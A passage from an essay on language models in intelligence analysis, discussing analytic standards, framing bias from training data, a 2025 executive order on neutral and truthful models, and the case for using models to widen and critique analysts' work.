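Some proposed reforms would increase the pressure. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025) recommends collecting, analyzing and distributing intelligence at the same time. That would get warnings to commanders sooner, but it could also remove the pauses in which a second person reads a report before anyone acts on it.

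### Analytic standards and neutrality rules

American analysts already work under rules that address several of these problems. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires them to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. McMahon (2024), a senior American intelligence analyst then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, examined whether AI can meet these standards.

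The directive also defines "unlikely" as 20 to 45 percent and "likely" as 55 to 80 percent. This would expose some of the errors in the missile example but hide others. The slanted estimate of 72 percent would appear as "likely" when the correct word was "unlikely". But the estimate of 40 percent that resulted from giving the move too much weight would appear as "unlikely", just like the correct 25 percent.

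A report can meet the standards in form and still reach the wrong judgment. A model can easily produce a section on alternatives, and readers may struggle to tell whether anyone seriously considered them. The false report about the Chinese ship followed a standard format, which apparently made commanders more willing to trust it. The Cipher Brief's *Case for analytic tradecraft reform* argues for keeping the profession's core principles but updating them for AI. To address framing bias, an update could require reviewers to check whether a draft omits inconvenient reports, as well as whether its sentences are accurate.

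Another approach is to set rules for the models that governments buy. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models should be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory. They should also be ideologically neutral, and developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into their answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

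The order would do little about framing bias from training data. It restricts judgments that developers encode on purpose, but a bias for or against a country may come from a newspaper archive without anyone intending it. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, including many that intelligence and defense analysts use. Analysts may benefit most from the provision that lets companies show compliance by disclosing a model's standing instructions or test results, since these could reveal a slant.

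People also disagree about what neutrality means. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as its main example of ideological dogma. Supporters see the order as removing a political bias that companies had added. Critics object that a government imposes its own political view when it decides which ideas count as dogma, and that companies may adjust their models to please whoever is buying.

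Foreign policy makes the problem harder because truthfulness and neutrality can conflict. A model that calls Russia's 2022 attack on Ukraine an invasion takes a side in a dispute between governments, but the term is accurate. Using "special military operation" and "invasion" equally often would make the model balanced but less accurate. A ministry could reasonably ask a supplier for a model that uses the same vocabulary for the same conduct, whichever country is responsible, but it would be a mistake to ask for equal sympathy towards every government's account.

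### The case for using the models

An agency can avoid a model's bias by not using the model. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by an American technology policy group, describes managers who banned generative AI or severely limited it, often to narrow tasks such as summarising documents. Some doubted that it could add much to the work of highly trained specialists. SCSP thought this hesitancy was a mistake because future systems would transform the profession. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, a September 2026 article, the former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier goes further and warns that American intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they notice.

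Bias is also a good argument against a ban, alongside competition and speed. Analysts without a model are still subject to mirror imaging, anchoring and their office's shared theory of the adversary. A model can help even if it is also biased, provided the two biases differ. Suppose the correct chance of an attack by Country A is 25 percent, the office's estimate is 50 percent and a model's is 15 percent. The average of the two estimates is 32.5 percent, which is closer to the truth than either. If the model had learned the office's assumptions and answered 45 percent, the average would be 47.5 percent, only slightly closer to the truth than the office's own estimate.

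A model can also suggest an explanation that nobody in the office has considered. When the missile example included the possibility that Country A feared a strike, the correct chance of an attack fell from 25 to 17 percent, below the level at which Country B puts its troops on alert. Such a suggestion could therefore prevent an alert that might have frightened Country A further. The model doesn't need to estimate the probabilities well, because the analyst can do that once the model has suggested the explanation.

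Models can read far more than a person can, including text in languages that nobody in the office knows. War on the Rocks (2024) suggested using them to translate foreign material and summarise "grey literature", meaning reports issued outside commercial publishing. The National Security Agency wants AI to help its analysts search very large collections of data, and its cybersecurity chief expects work that now takes days or weeks to go much faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). With a model's help, an analyst on Country A could read local newspapers that report a harvest festival on the day the reservists would have had to leave.

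Reading more sources does not guarantee better judgments. The financial analysts whom Xue and colleagues studied drew on more sources after adopting AI but made worse forecasts. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (*Studies in Intelligence*, 2024) accepted that AI might take over routine updates and help spark new insights, but warned that it could also become a crutch. Models were much weaker when it raised concerns about false summaries, but its concern that analysts will stop thinking for themselves applies however good the models are.

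War on the Rocks also proposed using models to look for flaws and inconsistencies in analysts' work. This carries less risk of framing bias than having models write drafts, because the analyst has already chosen the explanations and weighed the evidence. The duty officer could write an assessment of the missile unit, then ask a model which reports contradict it. If the model finds the report about reservists who are still at their jobs, the officer can read it and change the estimate. If the model's objection is instead that Country A is always aggressive, the officer can ask for the evidence. However, the officer still has to write the first draft, and many agencies hoped to save that work.
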